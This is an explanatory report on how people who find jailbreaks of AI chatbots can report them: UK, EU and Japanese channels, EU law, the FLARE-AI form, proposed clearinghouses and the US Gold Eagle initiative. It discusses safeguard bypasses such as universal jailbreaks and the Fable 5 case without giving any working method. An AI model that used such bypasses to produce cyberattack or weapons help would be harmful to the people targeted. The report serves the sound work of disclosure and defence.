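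Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* covers both bounty programmes and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. It draws on the institute's evaluations of leading models and its judging of the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition in attacking AI agents. Its starting point was NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. An address alone is not enough, since Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's and got only an automated reply.

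The post gives three main ingredients of a good programme:

- The developer defines the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It reviews its safeguards internally before the launch and deals with the weaknesses it finds.
- It makes reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

The second of these is partly meant to save money and staff time. If a developer opens a programme before fixing the easy jailbreaks, it will have to pay for, or at least read, hundreds of reports of jailbreaks its own staff could have found in an afternoon. The third would help with the trouble Google's staff described in reproducing reports.

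The paper cautions that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs mature security practices before it starts a programme, or it may mishandle the reports it gets. It also warns that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

They left several questions open, including what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used. Anthropic's severity scale partly answers the last question, but only for cyberattacks. Another open question was whether organisations could work together on attacks that transfer between models. CERT/CC had already tried this four months earlier with its note on Inception. The British advice is mainly for developers who want to run a good programme, and it does little for a finder when the model's developer has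 none.

### Where a finder in Britain can report

Neither British body appears to take jailbreak reports from the public. NCSC's *Vulnerability Reporting*, as archived in April 2026, has forms for government online services and for the NCSC's own website, but none for a private company's product.

Trendall (2024) reported in *Cabinet Office signs up cyber security firm to assess vulnerabilities* that the NCSC ran the government's vulnerability reporting service as a trial, and that the Cabinet Office then took it over and gave it to a new Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3). Researchers were finding hundreds of vulnerabilities in government websites each year. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service*, GC3 contacts the owner of a government system when the finder cannot. It promises a response within five working days and aims to assess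 the report within ten. CERT/CC gave Kuszmar much the same help, but GC3 offers it only for the public sector.

A jailbreak might qualify if it worked on a government department's chatbot. But GC3 tells finders to communicate a vulnerability only by the means listed in its published contact file. Such a chatbot probably runs on a commercial model, so a finder who followed this rule literally could not warn the model's developer, the only party able to retrain it.

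The AI Security Institute is much better placed to judge a jailbreak. The institute says it tests safeguards directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have given it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. It therefore has contacts at both companies. But the collaborations are voluntary, and the institute does not seem to advertise any way for an outside finder to use them.

### The EU's coordinators and its database

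The EU has more law on the subject. Four arrangements could be relevant to a jailbreak, and they differ in who must act and when.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What sets it off | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive, Article 12 | A finder or a developer | A vulnerability in a product or service | The national coordinator |
| European Vulnerability Database | Coordinators, vendors and other databases | A vulnerability that is already public | Everyone |
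| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | Active exploitation, or a severe security incident | The national coordinator and ENISA |
| AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system or a very capable general-purpose model | A serious incident | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office |

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, provides a reporting route for people who find vulnerabilities. Its Article 12, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 12 Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*, requires every member state to name one of its computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) as a coordinator. The coordinator acts as a "trusted intermediary" between the finder and the company if either asks. Its tasks include identifying and contacting the companies concerned, helping the finder and negotiating when to publish. This role is similar to CERT/CC's,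 but EU governments must provide it.

The directive also defines a vulnerability fairly broadly. According to the copy of the article on Springlex, the definition covers any weakness or flaw in an information and communications technology (ICT) product or service that a cyber threat could exploit. A hosted chatbot easily qualifies as an ICT service, and the definition does not require damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, a requirement in the CVE rules that jailbreaks have trouble meeting.

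It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "cyber threat", which EU law defines as anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. A jailbreak that produces phishing emails or attack code fits reasonably well. One that produces instructions for a nerve agent fits only if the definition is read very literally, and a coordinator's staff might fairly reply that they are not the right people to assess it. A finder whose jailbreak works on many subjects would do well to put the hacking examples first.

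Article 12 does not let the coordinator order a company to fix anything. National practice varies. Greece has named its coordinator in law but was still drafting the detailed rules, according to *CVD Policy*, a country-by-country list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA also says that national disclosure policies should protect ethical hackers who follow good practice from prosecution and civil liability. Such protection could help people who test for jailbreaks, but a developer could still close their accounts.

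ENISA runs the European Vulnerability Database, which collects information from CSIRTs, vendors and existing databases, according to ENISA's *Another step forward towards responsible vulnerability disclosure in Europe*. It records vulnerabilities after they become public, so it cannot help a finder reach a developer. It could still help customers learn about a jailbreak. But neither of CERT/CC's jailbreak notes has a CVE ID, so a database that relied on the CVE list would miss both unless a national team or a vendor added them.

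### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover a hosted chatbot?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

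Manufacturers file through a single online platform, which ENISA operates and upgraded on 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The notification goes to the coordinator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, and that coordinator passes it to the other countries where the product is available. Finders do not use the platform.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product depends on how people access it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application reached only through a browser is not. The guidance is not legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, but companies will probably follow it.

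On that test, a chatbot that exists only as a website falls outside the Act, but the big developers also offer apps. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its responsibility. A developer's own chatbot app seems to meet all three conditions, since the model runs on the developer's servers and the app can't answer anything without it. The Act could therefore cover a model when someone uses it through the phone app but not when they use it through a browser.

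The reporting duty is less clear for a company whose app relies on another developer's model, because the company did not design the model. If the model counts as a third-party component, the guidance requires the company to report active exploitation only when attackers have exploited the flaw in its own product. The company would also have to tell the model's developer about the flaw, unless it could confirm that the developer already knew.

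Even for a product, a jailbreak has to be reported only if it is an "actively exploited vulnerability". The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's private test doesn't meet that requirement, but a criminal's use might, because the developer owns the system and forbids such use, and developers sometimes detect it. However, the criminal has an ordinary account and never breaks into anything. If every jailbreak in criminal use counted, large developers might have to file early warnings almost daily, which legislators probably didn't intend.

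Developers that took the broad view would also have to consider old jailbreaks. A manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026, but it must report exploitation it learns of later, even if it already knew about the vulnerability. A developer that had known about Inception since 2025 could therefore have to report it for the first time if it discovered malicious use now.

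### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a serious incident by its consequences. The text adopted in 2024 covers any malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

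Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the more relevant duty is that of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".

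A jailbreak is not a serious incident by itself. If someone used one to write code that shut down a hospital, the word "indirectly" would probably bring the case within the definition, although the developer would first have to learn that its model was involved. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of Fable 5 in their own tests, so a developer would not have had to report it under this European rule, even though the US government suspended the model over it.

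The Cyber Resilience Act can apply earlier because it requires exploitation but not serious harm. It is unclear how the two laws fit together for a chatbot, though Orrick reports that the Commission may address the overlap in later guidance. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU also amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, partly to reduce overlaps with other laws.

Neither law sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope their proposed clearinghouse would give regulators a basis for setting such deadlines.

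### Intake and coordination in Japan

In Japan, two organisations share the work that CERT/CC does alone. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-affiliated body, receives reports from finders and checks them. JPCERT/CC, an independent non-profit, then contacts the vendors and agrees a publication date with them, normally aiming for 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. The two organisations publish the result on a joint site, Japan Vulnerability Notes. They have worked this way since 2004, under rules from the economy ministry.

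That division applies to software products. When a report concerns a website, IPA contacts the operator itself and JPCERT/CC is not normally involved. There is usually no public notice, because visitors have nothing to install once the operator has repaired the site. This makes sense for an online shop, but it could allow a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot to be reported, perhaps fixed, and never made public.

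The rules define a vulnerability as a security problem that lets attacks such as unauthorised access or computer viruses impair a program's functions or performance. This wording predates chatbots and doesn't clearly cover a model's behaviour. A jailbroken chatbot still works well from the user's point of view. A finder could argue that refusing dangerous requests is one of the chatbot's functions and that the jailbreak impairs it, but IPA could reasonably disagree.

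IPA has access to relevant expertise because it hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has published a guide to testing AI systems by attacking them. It is unclear whether IPA or JPCERT/CC has handled a jailbreak report.

### The same jailbreak in London, Berlin and Tokyo

Suppose a finder has a jailbreak that gets three American companies' chatbots to help break into corporate networks. Two of the companies have not replied to the finder. All three chatbots are available in a browser and as phone apps, and there is no sign that criminals know the method.

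In London, neither the NCSC's forms nor GC3's service fits a jailbreak report. The finder could write to the AI Security Institute, which might recognise the problem quickly and mention it to a developer it works with. But the institute has not publicly promised to do so, to reply or to negotiate a publication date. The finder would do better to go straight to CERT/CC.

In Berlin, the finder can report to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), anonymously or by name, and ask it to act as intermediary. The BSI would first have to accept that the jailbreak is a vulnerability. If it did, it could look for the right contacts at the two companies that have not replied and negotiate one publication date with all three companies. The BSI can also warn the public about insecure products, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2022, and the possibility of a warning would give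 a company some reason to answer.

The companies would not yet have to report anything under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody has exploited the jailbreak. If one of them later caught criminals using it through the phone app, the 24-hour deadline might apply. The company would first send the warning to the country of its main EU establishment, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. The BSI should then receive it, but the finder might never hear about it.

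In Japan, how a report is handled depends largely on how the finder describes the product. If IPA treats the chatbots as websites, it would contact the companies itself, but probably only if it considered the sites to be aimed at users in Japan. If it treats the phone apps as software products, JPCERT/CC could contact all three companies and publish a notice that names them. A finder who wants a public record should therefore test the jailbreak in the apps as well as the browser, and report it as a problem with the apps.

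## FLARE-AI and the proposals for a jailbreak clearinghouse

A finder in London, Berlin or Tokyo has to work out which national body might accept a jailbreak report, and usually has to write to each developer separately as well. Several groups want a single route that would take one report to every affected company. FLARE-AI, an online reporting form that connects to CERT/CC, came out in July 2026. A jailbreak clearinghouse, a central body that would assess reports and pass them to everyone affected, is still only a proposal. The US government launched a clearinghouse also in July, but it is for software vulnerabilities.

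### From a workshop to a shared form

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, the testing of AI systems by people who do not work for the developer. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share information about flaws. Shayne Longpre and others, including Lauren McIlvenny of AISIRT, developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted a disclosure coordination centre that would pass reports to all the developers concerned.

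Each of these measures does little without the others. If every developer opened a programme with its own form, someone with a jailbreak like Inception would still have to fill in eight forms. A standard form would not help much if developers kept refusing jailbreak reports.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before designing FLARE-AI. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers and four for coordinators, including two from CERT/CC. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part, but the list of participants does not include Microsoft, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI, the other four companies whose chatbots Inception had worked on.

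### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with the existing systems:

- Finders often do not know which systems exist or what happens to a report.
- The systems accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
- Some forms ask for far more information than others, and many leave out details that developers need.
- Organisations that receive a report rarely pass it on to others who need it.
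- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. The paper gives no figures, but this lack of awareness may help explain why CERT/CC published no more jailbreak notes after April 2025.

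Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: CERT/CC's, Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne and the AI Incident Database. Nine have a way to make a reported problem public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Someone reporting a jailbreak has fewer options, because two of those eight, Google's and OpenAI's security bounties, exclude jailbreaks. The survey is also slightly out of date, because Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms between July and September 2025, long before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

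OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the finder's location, and whether the finder used a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the problem or is about to, although recipients said they need this to decide which reports to handle first.

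### One jailbreak and four developers

Suppose a finder has a universal jailbreak that works on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and nobody seems to have misused it yet. To decide where to report it, the finder can use a FLARE-AI page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. With a page like that, Kuszmar would have learned about CERT/CC in 2024 without a journalist's help.

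The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the finder answers yes to the last, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities. This jailbreak has not caused harm and does not involve abuse material, but someone with bad intent could use it, so FLARE-AI would presumably classify it as a vulnerability. That classification postpones the argument over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, because CERT/CC and the developers still apply their own definitions.

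Only six fields are compulsory, covering the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The finder does not have to give contact details. The full form has up to 30 fields, with room for steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, and a session identifier that lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. A jailbreak report needs these optional fields, because without them the finder could name all four chatbots but leave out that the method works only one time in ten on Gemini.

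Some researchers were unsure how to report a flaw that affects several models, and whether to select each model separately. Longpre and colleagues do not include a solution in their summary of the main design changes, which is unfortunate because a shared form should be most useful in these cases.

The form also shows the finder which of a developer's policies the behaviour may violate, which helps the finder show that the behaviour counts as a flaw. But the finder has probably broken the same policies by testing the jailbreak. During the consultation, people objected that the label "Policy violations" sounded like an admission of wrongdoing. Longpre and colleagues changed it to "Potential policy violations", which is kinder but gives the finder no legal protection.

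FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, in which standard labels mark details such as the model, the flaw and its severity. A recipient's software can sort the report without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into the format CERT/CC uses.

The finder can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients based on the finder's earlier answers, and delivers the report through an automated connection or to an official email address. Having an email address does not guarantee a reply, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI.

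The finder should also remove dangerous content, such as weapons instructions, from an attachment before sending it to five organisations. The only check on sensitive material that Longpre and colleagues describe in detail is for child sexual abuse material.

If the finder sends the report to all four developers and CERT/CC at once, it is unclear who sets the embargo. The form has a field for publication plans, and the sample report in the paper gives a timeline of 1 to 30 days, which is shorter than CERT/CC's default of 45. But the recipients may not have agreed to the finder's plan, and each developer may propose a different date. It would be simpler to send the report only to CERT/CC and let its staff bring in the developers, or at least to tell every developer that CERT/CC is coordinating the case.

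The report reaches CERT/CC through VINCE. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, built the connection. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff then decide whether to coordinate the case. According to Carnegie Mellon University, McIlvenny says the staff can issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. CERT/CC has already published two notes about jailbreaks, so another is realistic. A CVE ID is much less likely, because neither case received one and the CVE Program's rules have since become less favourable to finders.

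CISA had used VINCE for its own cases since 2020, but on 17 September 2026 it moved to VINCE-NT, a platform it manages itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CISA is transferring its active cases and leaving the inactive ones on VINCE. It is unclear how the move affects CERT/CC's cases or the connection to FLARE-AI, so a finder should check that CERT/CC has confirmed receipt.

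### What FLARE-AI's designers have tested

Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers ran into unclear terms, missing "unknown" options and file uploads with no space for an explanation, and the team fixed these problems. These tests are decent evidence that people can complete the form.

Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up their assessment or improves coordination. They also have no data on whether it leads to more fixes. For jailbreaks, the most important comparison would be how many of the affected developers learn of each one, and how soon, with and without FLARE-AI.

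Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project "early-stage" in August 2026. No note CERT/CC had published by 1 October has a title that describes a jailbreak, but this is weak evidence against FLARE-AI. A 45-day embargo on a report from late July would have ended only in September, and CERT/CC can settle a case without publishing anything.

Submitting the form also does not fulfil anyone's legal duties. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance, so a company that must report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office still has to do so separately.

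### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but cannot assess it, negotiate over it or pay for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do all of this. They expect that to take time, so they also ask developers to make four changes now.

One proposal is to narrow the confidentiality agreements in the bounties. Another is to publish the rules for grading severity in enough detail that a biosecurity expert, for example, could tell whether a submission qualifies. The proposals also include reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies.

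If a developer grades jailbreaks of its own models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the finder should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each overruling in its published statistics. A developer that often overruled experts would look bad, even if outsiders never saw the jailbreaks.

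The appeal has a precedent. Longpre and colleagues report that Cattell and colleagues ran their trial of an independent panel at DEF CON 32. Participants submitted reports with statistical evidence, and the panel settled disputes. But disputes are easier to settle at a weekend event with a willing developer than when a $50,000 reward is at stake.

The proposed clearinghouse resembles CERT/CC, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite as their model, but it would do more:

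| | CERT/CC | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Users and outside researchers, after an identity check |
| Severity | No score in either jailbreak note | A standard rubric, with outside specialists to check dangerous answers |
| Who learns of the jailbreak during the embargo | Affected vendors, and others CERT/CC trusts | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, simultaneously |
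| Length of the embargo | 45 days by default | "Reasonable time to fix" |
| Payment | None | A bounty that participating developers fund |
| Publication | A vulnerability note | The finder's own account, and statistics on each model's jailbreaks and time to fix |

The statistics may be the most valuable item. CERT/CC's two notes do not show when, or in most cases whether, a developer fixed anything. A table of how many days each model stayed vulnerable would let customers compare models and give slow developers a reason to fix problems sooner.

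The clearinghouse would check identities because it would handle methods for getting models to help with weapons. The check would also deter some of the people the clearinghouse is for, since someone who has broken a developer's usage policy may not want to give their name to an organisation that developer funds. CERT/CC's anonymous reporting route should therefore stay open alongside the clearinghouse.

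It also isn't obvious that governments should receive jailbreak reports at the same time as developers. The US government shut down Fable 5 within a day of hearing about a bypass. If a report to the clearinghouse could have the same result, developers would have a strong reason not to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the embargo to apply to everyone, but an embargo normally restricts publication and would not stop an agency from using its own powers. The clearinghouse would need to agree with governments on when they would act before a developer had a chance to respond.

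Paying researchers for reports would remove their financial reason to choose a confidential bounty over a coordinator. Rewarding 100 universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's top rate of $50,000 each would cost $5 million, which looks manageable if the large developers share it. But universal jailbreaks can be different combinations of the same simple techniques, so the clearinghouse would have the same problem as Google in deciding which ones are new.

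Part of this exists already. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bug bounty for AI systems that accepts reports about any company's products and coordinates between finders and vendors. Figueroa probably disclosed an earlier ChatGPT jailbreak through 0DIN. But one organisation runs it, and it falls far short of a body that all the main developers fund and whose grades they accept.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say their ideas overlap with proposals from the Center for a New American Security, the Frontier Model Forum, Guidelight and SecureBio. But no organisation has publicly offered to run the clearinghouse, and no developer has promised to fund it.

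### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it regularly to share both jailbreaks and ways to block them.

This private channel is better than a public clearinghouse for some purposes. Companies can exchange working prompts, and the examples they use to retrain their classifiers, without involving anyone outside. They already employ people who can use this material.

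But the person who finds a jailbreak has no part in the agreement. They cannot submit the jailbreak through it directly, find out whether the developer they told passed it on, or hold any of the companies to a deadline. Developers outside the Forum, possibly including those with the weakest safeguards, do not benefit. A member may also prefer not to tell a competitor that its own model has failed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with rivals, even when the rivals' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Their 2025 research may have missed private exchanges, which is a good reason to publish at least the number of jailbreaks that members share.

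The agreement and a clearinghouse could work together. The clearinghouse would take reports from outsiders and keep the public record, and the companies would use their own channel to exchange material too dangerous to share more widely.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration suspended Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

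Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities so that organisations do not interfere with each other's work. It also finds and validates vulnerabilities, sets priorities for fixing them and helps to distribute patches. The order's section on the clearinghouse does not mention jailbreaks, safeguards or the behaviour of models. Despite its name, the clearinghouse is for flaws that people find with AI, mostly in ordinary software. It would cover bugs like those in SGLang but not a way of talking ChatGPT into helping with a cyberattack, since nobody can find such a jailbreak by scanning code or remove it by sending users a patch.

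The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Officials told reporters they would use models including Anthropic's Mythos to look for more, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury manages it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers. The order makes the Treasury formally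 responsible, but CISA seems to handle much of the work of receiving reports.

In August CISA described Gold Eagle as a way to screen reports and remove duplicates. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. The Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. CISA also tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerability disclosure, though it has since moved its own cases to VINCE-NT.

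*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts think that the government has promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It would not help a finder whose jailbreak report a developer has ignored.

Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the reporting chain that the federal initiatives call for. The government could also extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks fairly easily, because it already works with AI companies and with CERT/CC's parent institute. But Anthropic, at least, might hesitate to report jailbreaks to Gold Eagle, because the officials involved would include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amazon's chief executive called about Fable 5.

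### Theft, workload and companies that stay out

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Their main answer is that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and the finder decides who gets each one. But they also describe plans for recipients to retrieve reports and send updates back to finders, which would seem to require some stored record.

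Even without a central store, recipients keep copies of the reports. If ten organisations receive a report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A single well-protected clearinghouse could be safer than ten organisations holding copies, but a break-in there would expose every open case at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would especially tempt attackers because it might also host data for training classifiers.

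Jailbreak reports held by a clearinghouse could be stolen. CERT/CC has taken a similar risk for decades by holding details of unfixed software vulnerabilities, but a thief could use a stolen jailbreak immediately. A clearinghouse could limit the damage by storing methods separately from the dangerous answers they produced, deleting the answers once its specialists had graded them, and keeping embargoes short.

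Staffing is probably the more immediate problem. CERT/CC already turns down valid reports when it is short of time, and AI tools are finding ordinary vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a conference in August 2026. Gold Eagle could reduce CERT/CC's work by removing duplicates, or increase it by finding more vulnerabilities that need a coordinator.

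Jailbreaks are also slow to check. To test one on eight services, with ten dangerous questions and ten attempts at each question, someone has to collect and grade 800 answers. Software can do much of this, but the automated grader in Anthropic's public demo made mistakes. Only specialists can tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, and CERT/CC's staff are mainly experts in computer security.

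An easier form could make this worse by attracting more trivial reports. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, because a search for exact copies would miss them. Still, a complete, structured report saves the recipient time. CERT/CC could give priority to universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. If developers want CERT/CC to handle many more jailbreaks than these, they should help pay for the staff.

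FLARE-AI, Gold Eagle and the Forum's agreement are all voluntary for developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that FLARE-AI depends on developers' willingness to engage.

Companies may avoid reporting jailbreaks for legal reasons. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. An AI developer could have the same worry about admitting to a dangerous jailbreak. A 2015 US law protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, and from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if it is still in force, it may not cover a jailbreak that involves biology rather than computers.

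A clearinghouse would not need a developer's consent to test a hosted chatbot through an ordinary account, grade the answers, notify the company and publish how long the jailbreak kept working. It would need the developer's cooperation for the fix, the developer's share of the bounty and the exchange of training data, but not for the public record. CERT/CC showed this in 2025 when it named eight services as affected, although only one of their developers had supplied a statement.

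But the clearinghouse would need permission to keep testing. A developer that did not want to appear in the statistics could close the testers' accounts for breaking its usage policy. Companies that join could promise not to do this, but those that stay out are the most likely to do it. Legislators could solve this by giving accredited testers a safe harbour that binds every developer, which would be a much smaller step than forcing companies to join.
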